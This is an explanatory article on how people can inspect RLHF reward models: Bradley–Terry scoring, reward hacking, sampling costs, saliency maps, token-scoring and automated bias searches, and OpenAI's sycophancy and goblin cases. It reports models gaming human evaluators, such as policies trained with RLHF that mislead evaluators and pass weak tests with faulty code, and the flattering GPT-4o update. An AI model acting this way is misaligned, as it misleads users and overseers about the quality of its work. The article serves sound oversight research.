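# Human inspection of reward models as a remedy for failures of reinforcement learning from human feedback

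## What Casper et al. proposed, and how a reward model can fail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, mostly language models, toward goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule. People compare pairs of the model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any output a numerical score. Further training then pushes the first model, called the policy, toward outputs that score highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the present form of the method in 2017, and the release of ChatGPT made it famous. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one of three kinds of training that now follow a language model's initial training on text. The other two are instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format from examples, and a newer kind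 of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify. RLHF covers qualities that are hard to quantify, such as tone and style.

Because the policy trains on the reward model's scores, faults in the scores pass into the policy. As a possible remedy, people could examine and correct the reward model, or judge outputs themselves during training, in addition to supplying comparisons. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's flaws and possible repairs, is a starting point for this idea, though it discusses the remedy less than one might expect.

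### The three steps

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they are panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Lambert offers two possible replies. The blunt one tells the user to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warmer one acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run, one or two points to get across, and rest.

In the first step, a human evaluator reads both replies and marks the better one, for example the warmer one. These choices, collected over many prompts, make up the preference data. In the second step, developers fit the reward model. They usually start from a copy of the language model and add a small final layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and reply into one number, the score. Fitting adjusts the model until the replies that evaluators chose tend to score above the ones they rejected.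 In the third step, the policy writes new replies, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. Lambert says this step often runs to thousands or millions of batches, so using a reward model instead of human readers saves a great deal of human work. Developers often repeat the whole cycle, collecting new comparisons on what the updated policy writes.

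The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If two replies to the same prompt have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If the warm reply scores 2.5 and the blunt one 1.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting minimises a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the evaluator's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the evaluator picked the warm reply and 1.31 if they picked the blunt one. In the second case, fitting pulls the two scores closer together.

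Pairwise data identify only differences in reward, according to a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Adding 10 to the score of every reply to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. A score of 2.5 therefore means nothing on its own, and a person checking it needs to compare it with the score of another reply to the same prompt.

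The comparison data also don't record how much better the preferred output is. In an example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators always recognise outputs of type A as worth 1. They value outputs of type B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when they overlook the outputs' merit. B's average value is 4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model that fits the data perfectly scores A about 0.4 above B.

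### How the scores go wrong

The most obvious cause of failure is wrong labels. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not ground truth, because an evaluator may mistake a longer reply for a more helpful one or reward confidence in a wrong answer. Casper and colleagues say that fatigue, time pressure and payment per example, which encourages people to take shortcuts, also lead to wrong labels. Even careful evaluators can make mistakes if they see only part of the situation. In one robotics experiment, evaluators judged flat renderings of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, because this looked the same on screen as reaching for the object.

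Correct labels do not guarantee a good reward model either. Many scoring rules can fit the same preference data, even an infinite amount of it, and the model may learn one that people never intended, which is called misgeneralisation. Suppose the correct answer in every training pair also sounds more confident. A model that scores confidence then fits the labels as well as one that scores correctness, and only a confident wrong answer would reveal the difference between them.

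OpenAI described a similar failure in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 was released, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI does not say whether this signal was a model fitted to human comparisons, so the case may be related to reward model misgeneralisation rather than an instance of it. The fault was detectable in the scores, but the company found it only after users and staff had noticed the habit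 in several released models.

Reward hacking appears once the policy trains against the scores. It means scoring well on the reward model while doing worse at what people wanted. A reward model is most reliable on outputs like those it was fitted to. Optimisation moves the policy away from them, toward whatever scores highest, and some of those scores are high by mistake. Developers hold this back by subtracting a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

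$$\text{training reward} = r(x, y) - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $r(x, y)$ is the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Casper and colleagues report that language models often learn to produce nonsensical text without this penalty.

Lambert writes that the score typically keeps rising while quality peaks and then falls. This differs from overfitting because the policy gets better at earning the score on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score is the wrong target. Yuntao Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This test probably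 understates the problem, since any mistake the evaluators made consistently would appear in both halves, and both models would reward it.

### What the survey contains on human oversight

Casper and colleagues list three ways to address problems with the reward model. The first, headed "Using direct human oversight", is a single sentence. They write that learning a reward model is efficient, but that "it might be necessary to directly provide rewards" for training "in certain safety-critical situations". They cite a 2017 paper by MacGlashan and colleagues, but do not name the situations, describe a procedure or estimate the labour.

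The sentence is about direct reward, not inspection. In direct reward, a person scores an output during training, with no reward model in between. Inspection means examining the reward model itself, through its scores or its internals, to find what it rewards. Direct reward removes the reward model, and by the survey's definition a method without one is no longer RLHF. It also has the problems with human scores that the survey describes a few pages earlier. People calibrate numerical scores poorly, find them harder to give than comparisons, agree less with each other, and are swayed by the order of the examples. The proposal is a reasonable fallback when the stakes are high, but it does not repair a faulty reward model.

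The best material for a case for inspection is elsewhere in the survey, in section 3.2.3, on evaluation. Developers fit reward models because they do not know the true reward, so they cannot compare a model with it. Instead, they usually test the model indirectly, by training a policy on it and having people judge what the policy writes. Casper and colleagues object that the result also depends on the training algorithm, the computing budget and many other choices, so a bad policy does not prove a bad reward model. They also object that the test relies on human approval, which the reward model learned from too, so "training and evaluation failures will be correlated."

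In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. It began to withdraw the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training had included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before launch, the company tried the model with a small group of users and looked at the same kind of ratings, among other things. The results looked good, and the company launched the update even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The ratings were only part of the cause, since OpenAI blames several changes that together weakened its main reward signal, and it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. But OpenAI had relied on user approval in both training and testing, and the expert testers who noticed a problem were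 judging the model by something else.

Three other passages help, to different degrees:

- Section 5, on transparency, asks companies to disclose a report on how they evaluated the reward model and what they found. The evaluation "should involve red teaming", which means a deliberate search for inputs that bring out failures. This is the nearest the authors come to asking for inspection.
- Section 4.3 suggests that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could help people verify how a model reaches its decisions. The authors have AI models in general in mind, and they call human-understandable explanation an unsolved problem.
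- Appendix A revises the formal account of feedback so that an evaluator may see more than the output, for instance through interpretability tools. The tools in this account look into the policy. Turning them on the reward model is an extension, though a natural one, since a reward model is normally a language model with a different last layer.

Few outsiders could have inspected a reward model at the time. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observed in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that developers had rarely released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, although finished language models received heavy scrutiny. This has partly changed. Lambert dates the research literature on reward models to 2024, when the first benchmark, RewardBench, appeared, and lists more than a dozen successors. A benchmark scores the reward model directly, without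 training a policy, which answers the first objection. It answers the second only where the correct response is known independently of anyone's approval.

### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues sort every problem they discuss into two classes. Better methods could deal with a tractable problem inside RLHF. Overcoming a fundamental one would take a method that is no longer RLHF, so developers must either avoid it by using something else or compensate with other safety measures. (The survey twice states that RLHF "could" fully address the fundamental problems. A "not" has evidently dropped out, as its closing discussion makes clear.) The authors call the line between the classes soft, and their reasons are short:

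| Problem | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators make simple mistakes | Tractable | Better working conditions and quality checks reduce them |
| Evaluators see too little | Tractable | Developers can show them everything the policy observes |
| Reward models are hard and costly to evaluate | Tractable | Developers can perform "thorough and expensive evaluations" |
| Reward models misgeneralise from correct labels | Fundamental, but marginal | Better sampling helps; a finite sample cannot cover every case |
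| People cannot judge hard tasks well | Fundamental | Human cognitive capacity is limited |
| Policies can game human judgement | Fundamental | People remain fallible, especially under optimisation pressure |
| Optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | Fundamental | Any imperfection leaves the possibility open |

Inspecting a reward model involves both tractable and fundamental problems. Evaluating a reward model counts as tractable, so more money and patience should lead to progress. But the inspector must often decide whether a reply deserved its high score, and on a hard enough task, human ability to judge the reply is a fundamental limit. This limit restricts an inspector less than an evaluator labelling pairs, because the inspector can choose the question. For example, anyone can check whether the word "goblin" raises a score, even on a physics problem they could not solve.

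### What people can check by hand

The most direct control a person can have is over a single reward. They read an output during training and set its score themselves, as the survey's one sentence describes. Errors in the reward model then do not affect that output's score, but this protects only the outputs the person reads, and a training run may produce millions.

People can also look for faults in what the policy writes during or after training, without setting any reward. This can expose a problem whatever its source, but does not identify the source. In 2025, OpenAI's testers sensed that something was off about the model's manner, but they could not tell from that which reward signal to change.

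People can instead check the reward model. If it scores a feature wrongly, the error affects every output with that feature, so finding one error can matter for a whole training run. People can also check before any policy has trained against the scores. But the outputs most likely to get undeservedly high scores may not exist at that point, because it takes a policy in training to produce them.

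## Deciding what people check, and how much

Having people reward the policy directly takes far more of their time than the alternatives, because they must judge every output it trains on. When people review outputs, they need to check only a sample, and when they inspect the reward model, they can sometimes answer a question with a few hundred examples. The effectiveness of all three methods depends on how often people notice errors, and they miss many on hard tasks.

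### Scoring outputs during training

The method that Casper and colleagues cite for direct reward comes from robotics. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), a trainer watched a small wheeled robot and pressed buttons on a game controller to praise or discourage its movements. The robot chose a movement every 33 milliseconds, and each press, worth +1, +4 or −1, changed the policy directly. The trainer, who was a co-author, taught the robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each.

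Their algorithm is called COACH. If the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the trainer responds with feedback $f$, the policy's parameters $\theta$ change by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, f \, \frac{\nabla_\theta \, \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gave to that action, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Positive feedback makes the action more probable and negative feedback makes it less so. The robot version also spread each press over recent movements, so the trainer did not have to judge them one by one.

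The feedback also depends on how the learner has behaved so far. In a separate experiment, online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal, scoring each step from −50 to 50. In the last round every dog took the same mediocre route. Workers whose dog had behaved badly until then gave its first step +9.8 on average, while those whose dog had taken the mediocre route all along gave −18.3. People were judging improvement, which is close to what reinforcement learning calls the advantage: how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour. COACH interprets feedback in this way. Algorithms that treat it as a fixed reward can go wrong, and MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners fell into loops that kept earning praise. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, showed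 that COACH can behave sub-optimally even with advantage feedback, and proved that a modified version converges.

An evaluator scoring a language model's replies over a long run might drift in the same way, becoming stricter as the replies improve. One person could score all the replies to a prompt together, and the algorithm could use only the differences between those scores. That should remove much of the drift.

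In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a reward model because they considered direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their evaluators instead compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per pair. They judged less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which people made in less than an hour. The researchers estimate that the reward model cut the human input by a factor of about 1,000.

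Suppose a language model's training run takes 600 steps, each with 64 prompts and 8 responses per prompt. That makes 307,200 outputs. At two minutes each, scoring them would take 10,240 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. Two minutes is plausible for a short factual check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, reports that people checked 25.2 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. Longer outputs would take more time. At ten minutes each, scoring the same run would take 51,200 hours.

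A large developer could afford this for a short run. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, paid online workers $15 for a session of about an hour, and at that rate 10,240 hours would cost about $154,000. The scoring would also slow the run, since each step has to wait for 512 scores. A hundred evaluators working in parallel would need about ten minutes per step, or more than 100 hours in total.

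*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists three obstacles that money does not remove: a person may be unable to see everything the policy did, to judge it, or to express its value as a number. Having people assign rewards directly therefore suits short runs on tasks that they judge well and for which an error in a reward model would be dangerous.

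### Reading a sample of outputs

Suppose an error occurs in a share $p$ of outputs, and an evaluator notices a share $d$ of the cases they read. The probability of noticing at least one case in $n$ independent outputs is $1 - (1 - pd)^n$. For a probability of 95%, the evaluator needs to read

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - pd)} \approx \frac{3}{pd}$$

outputs. For an error in 1 of 1,000 outputs, that is about 3,000 if the evaluator never misses a case, and about 6,000 if they notice half. At two minutes each, the reading takes 100 or 200 hours, which is 1% or 2% of the cost of direct reward in the imaginary run.

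False alarms add to the work. Among 6,000 outputs there would be about six real cases, of which the evaluator notices three. If the evaluator also wrongly rejects 5% of the good outputs, that adds about 300 false alarms, and someone has to reread all the rejected outputs to find the three real cases.

The calculation assumes that the sample resembles what the trained policy will produce. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, so an error that the reward model scores highly may be very rare at first and frequent later. Christiano and colleagues saw a related problem when they collected comparisons only at the start of training, and the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

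Spreading the reading over the training run is therefore better. An evaluator with 6,000 outputs to read could take 600 from each of ten stages. Each batch is too small to reliably catch an error that occurs in 1 in 1,000 outputs. But if training makes the error ten times as common, an evaluator who notices only half the cases still has a 95% chance of finding it in a single batch.

### Inspecting the reward model

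Inspectors can choose inputs that test for a suspected error instead of waiting for one to turn up. An inspector who suspects that a reward model gives flattering replies higher scores can take 200 replies, add a flattering opening to a copy of each, and compare the scores. Each original and its copy form a counterfactual pair, meaning two responses to the same prompt that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. If flattery made no difference, the flattering version would score higher in about half the pairs, and chance alone would rarely take that share above 57%. Writing the pairs takes about seven hours at two minutes each, and scoring them takes very little compute.

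People who inspect a reward model can only check for features they have thought of. Software can help suggest others, and so can reading outputs, which is a reason to spend some hours on output review even though inspection takes less time. On hard tasks, inspectors, like output reviewers, must be able to tell whether a response deserves its score.

### How often people notice errors

Early studies found that people missed many errors. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to find faults in summaries, with no time limit. When the writer of a summary had planted a flaw and made it hard to detect, evaluators found it 27% of the time. Casper and colleagues cite the same work as finding that evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

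RLHF can make errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. After RLHF, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but correctness barely improved. In one question-answering set-up, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%, above the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two options they had.

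For programs, the researchers trained the policy on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, as a simple stand-in for human judgement. They chose this because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. The policy then learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests, and its code became harder to read.

These rates can go into the sampling formula, again for an error in 1 of 1,000 outputs:

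| Evaluator | Share of cases noticed | Outputs to read | Hours at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never misses a case | 100% | 3,000 | 100 |
| Wen and colleagues, before RLHF | 59% | 5,100 | 170 |
| Wen and colleagues, after RLHF | 35% | 8,600 | 290 |
| Saunders and colleagues | 27% | 11,100 | 370 |

The rows cover different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the evaluators. They suggest that planning for people to catch the error in half the cases is optimistic when errors are subtle. Inspection still takes modest effort compared with using human scores directly as the reward, where missed errors also do more harm because each wrong score trains the policy.

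More recent studies compare people with stronger models. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave online workers hard questions, including some on detecting deception. The majority answer among several workers was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini. The workers were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

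Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks related to AI safety, such as spotting unsafe plans. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The researchers had selected tasks that were difficult for models, so the gap would not be this small everywhere. But on 12.7% of items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong. People's errors were also less correlated with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60). A person can therefore add to a check even when a model is more accurate overall.

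### Help from AI

The usual way to address limited human capacity is to give evaluators an AI assistant. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, a model suggested eight criticisms of each summary, and evaluators found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without them. This higher detection rate would cut the sample in the table from 11,100 outputs to about 6,700.

Jain and colleagues tested several ways of helping people fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker that searched the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while individual people judged 75.1% correctly. The researchers then gave people only the 280 sentences (15%) on which the AI was least confident, and used the AI's verdict for the rest. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people also saw the AI's search results and quotations from web pages. This approach also saves labour,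 but people never see the errors that the AI makes confidently.

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI had got wrong. Those who saw only the search results and quotations did better than unaided people where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, quotations no longer helped, and the full display, with the AI's verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy.

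Other forms of help have had similar problems. Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers on the items where it was least sure. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but mostly because people adopted correct suggestions. Shi and colleagues tried offering candidate answers and, separately, splitting the task into parts. On items the model got wrong, human accuracy fell from about 36% to 21% or 22%. The drop was large with both kinds of help, but the researchers call the comparison observational, so the help may not explain all of it.

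Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told evaluators that the model was usually but not always right. Reading arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong but brought no overall gain. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

Casper and colleagues object that an AI assistant must itself be trustworthy, and that checking this raises the original problem again. They call this the "bootstrapping problem" and conclude that AI feedback cannot be a complete solution. The human studies suggest that even an assistant's ordinary mistakes can do harm, because people copy them. The danger is greatest if the assistant was trained on data similar to the reward model's, since it may then give high ratings to the same features that the reward model wrongly favours.

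The best results came when the assistant gave people something to check, such as a specific criticism or a quotation, instead of an answer to accept. People then have to trust the assistant less, but they still have to trust it somewhat because it selects what they see. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for a person's judgement before showing any advice. Developers could also have people evaluate some outputs without AI help, to measure whether the help makes them better evaluators or only more likely to agree with the assistant.

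### The GPT-4o launch

In all these studies the researchers knew the right answers, but OpenAI did not when it reviewed the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT flatter its users. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including the reward signal built from user ratings, and the automated tests and user trial had generally gone well.

Expert testers also talked to the model in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Their checklist did not explicitly include sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Some testers warned that the model "felt" slightly off, but this was the only argument for holding the update back, and the company chose to launch it.

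The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call" and changed its rules. Behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch. The company committed to acting on qualitative warnings even when user tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, for some launches, an early trial for volunteers.

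The new rule is sensible, but one case is not enough to judge how much weight such warnings deserve. OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they often did, blocking every launch over a vague impression would hold back many good updates.

A more specific suspicion would have been easier to act on. Users don't rate outputs during training, so the new signal presumably came from a model that predicted ratings. Staff could have given this model pairs of replies, one agreeing with a mistaken user and one correcting them, to see which scored higher. At two minutes a pair, checking 200 pairs would have taken less than a working day.

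## Finding errors in a reward model

The pair test for flattery works only if someone already suspects flattery. Researchers have tried several ways to find out which biases to suspect, including heat maps that show what a reward depends on and software that proposes and tests hundreds of possible biases.

### Visualising a learned reward

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, applied saliency maps to reward models for simple games. A saliency map is a heat map of where changes to a model's input most affect its output. In one game, an agent on a small grid earns a point for reaching a goal square. The researchers trained a reward model on the true points, and its outputs matched them closely. But the maps showed that the model mostly ignored the image from before each move, which it needed to locate the goal.

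The researchers guessed that the model gave a point whenever it detected no goal, since an agent standing on the goal hides it. They tested this with hand-edited images. When they removed the goal, the model gave almost a full point, although the agent had reached nothing. When they put two goals on the grid and the agent on one of them, the model gave about zero. The training data contained no human mistakes, so the model had misgeneralised from perfect labels. In the Atari game Seaquest, the maps showed that another reward model relied on the score display.

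The maps also drew attention to faults that mattered little. A policy trained on the faulty grid reward did about as well as one trained on the true reward, even with two goals on the grid. Removing Seaquest's score display made the learned reward much noisier, but a policy trained on that reward still earned 540 points, compared with 712 with the display. A policy's behaviour depends on how rewards compare with each other, so multiplying them all by ten changes nothing, while swapping the best and second-best outcomes can change a lot. A saliency map does not distinguish between such changes. Michaud and colleagues also warn that a map can miss a real problem and give a false sense of security.

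Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, tried simplifying a reward before displaying it. They replace the reward $r$ with

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma \, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after action $a$, $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards, and $\Phi$ is any function of the state. The added terms never change which policy is best. Software can therefore choose the $\Phi$ that brings most rewards close to zero, or makes them vary smoothly. When the researchers deliberately disguised a simple reward, this recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from preference comparisons on the same grids stayed noisy, which suggests that they contained real errors.

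This method offers little for language models. A reward model normally scores a whole reply at once, so the added terms amount to a constant for each prompt, which an inspector already removes by comparing replies to the same prompt.

### Scoring every one-word answer

An inspector can test every possible answer when answers are very short. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the units of text that a language model processes, such as words, parts of words and symbols. Reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 of them, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000.

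Of two reward models from the same developer, one scored variants of "love" highest and gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence. The other scored variants of "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mainly to fragments of computer code.

The researchers also compared the models' rankings with one from a website where 12,515 users had ranked more than 7,000 things, people and concepts by choosing between pairs. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the users. So two models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, while a model and the users did so about 65% of the time.

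Names of identity groups scored very low. The website's users ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models' average rank was around 6,600th. The users' ranking is only a rough standard, because they are not a representative sample and they saw pictures. But one model scored "homosexuals" below almost every fragment of code, which is clearly wrong even without a human ranking for comparison. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected replies in preference data, so the models learn to penalise them.

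Some differences between reward models come from the language models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with 54 prompts. For positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The difference remained when the researchers trained both kinds on identical preference data, so an inspector who read only that data would not find the cause.

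Scoring every possible answer quickly becomes impossible as answers get longer. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers and 2 quadrillion three-token ones. The 2025 study therefore also used an algorithm that swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. It finds extreme answers without scoring every candidate, but it can miss some, and many of the highest-scoring answers it found were ungrammatical strings that a policy would be unlikely to write. One-word answers also cannot show whether a model rewards flattery, padding or a convincing wrong argument.

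### Searching for biases automatically

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models come up with the suspicions. They examined Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that was then first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Their search has six steps:

1. **Propose candidates.** The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as requests for an opinion on politics. Language models turned each topic into many prompts and answered them, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model then read the answers with their scores and suggested features that were more common in the high-scoring ones.
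2. **Build counterfactual pairs.** A language model rewrites an answer to add the feature, changing as little else as possible.
3. **Average the score difference.** For a feature $A$, the strength of the bias is the average of $r(x, y_{\text{with}}) - r(x, y_{\text{without}})$ over many prompts $x$ and pairs of answers.
4. **Compare with an AI judge.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads each pair and picks the better answer. The feature counts as a bias if the average score difference is positive but the judge prefers the version with the feature less than half the time.
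5. **Refine.** The software keeps the most promising candidates, and a language model writes variations on them. The main runs had five rounds and tested 320 candidates per topic.
6. **Check.** The remaining candidates go through the test again with new prompts and with rewrites by three models from different companies. People then remove duplicates and features that they do not consider undesirable.

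This left 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics. In a final test on unseen prompts, 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. Five of the ten show the variety:

| Feature | Type of prompt | Score difference, by rewriter | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Unsourced quotation from an official | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% |
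| Claim to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% |
| Mistakes that get people caught | Unethical behaviour | +0.12 to +1.87 | 21–57% |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% |

The triple spaces show what the refining step can add. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, and the language model proposed spelling errors as a feature. The reward model penalised spelling errors, and it penalised the next variation, repeated words, even more. But it rewarded extra spaces, which led to triple spaces. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 1.2 predicts that people would choose the triple-spaced answer 77% of the time. The bias also depended on the topic. Triple spaces added 2.37 points in replies about conspiracy theories but subtracted 3.68 points in workplace emails, so an audit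 using only emails would have found a penalty instead.

The search had found only the unsourced quotations, so people had to recognise the broader problem of made-up events. The researchers suspected that the model rewarded invented details in general, and tested this with a feature they wrote by hand. Adding subtly false details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the answers with these details in only 15.6% of pairs. This bias is more worrying than the one towards extra spaces, since a policy is much more likely to invent details than to triple its spacing.

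People therefore still choose the topics, generalise from narrow findings and make the final selection. This takes little time, because usually no more than five candidates per topic reach them. But they see only candidates that the judge has marked as bad. If the judge and the reward model share a bias, such as favouring a confident tone, the search discards that bias as a candidate and nobody reviews it. To catch such biases, a developer could have people review a sample of the features that the reward model favoured and the judge approved of.

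The judge can also object to something people would want. Suggesting professional help to someone in distress may be out of place in a reply about a faked moon landing, but many people would not call it a fault. Wang and colleagues printed examples for readers to assess, but did not measure how often people agree with Claude about these pairs.

The rewriting is another source of error. Long bullet points in TikTok ideas raised the score by 6.37 points with one model's rewrites and by 0.27 with another's, so the first model had probably changed something else. In a separate test, the researchers planted biases in a reward model and checked whether the proposal step detected them. It worked best when a fair share of the sampled answers had the feature and a fair share did not. Features that the sampled models never produce are therefore easy to miss, although refinement may still find some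 of them.

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes a newer method that finds candidate objectives by comparing versions of a policy saved during training. A language model describes how the answers are changing, and the software keeps the description that best explains the reward. It then repeats the process on the cases that remain unexplained, producing a short weighted list of objectives in plain language. The paper reports that this list accounts for over 90% of the reward's behaviour. In one case study, the list showed that training was making the policy more permissive about illegal acts. The drawback is that someone must train a policy first.

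In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to explain a reward model's scores. They test its explanations on counterfactual rewrites and use the reward model's scores on these rewrites as the training signal. The trained explainer can then be reused on new pairs.

### The goblin investigation

OpenAI worked in the other direction, from a strange habit in ChatGPT's outputs back to a reward. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. The check found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

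With GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a bigger increase in goblin mentions, and a second analysis pointed to the "Nerdy" personality. Judging by its shares of ChatGPT's responses and goblin mentions, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of this. But the habit seemed to grow from one model to the next, so staff suspected that training was also a cause.

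A comparison of training outputs with and without the creature words then singled out the Nerdy reward signal. The signal scored outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of datasets, but this figure doesn't show how much higher. The outputs also weren't pairs that differed only in the creature word, so an answer with a goblin in it may have been more playful in other ways, which the signal was meant to reward. Replacing only the creature word and scoring the answer again would have separated the effect of the word from the effect of playfulness.

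The signal applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, but the habit spread beyond it. Staff tracked the words during training and found that their use increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the policy's outputs, including some that mentioned goblins, became examples for later training and strengthened the habit. GPT-5.5's training examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Staff also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

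The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. Employees noticed its frequent mentions of goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, and the company added an instruction to Codex to suppress them. Staff had counted the creature words in November, and they might have found the cause months earlier if they had also compared the reward scores then.

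### Whether people understand explanations of rewards

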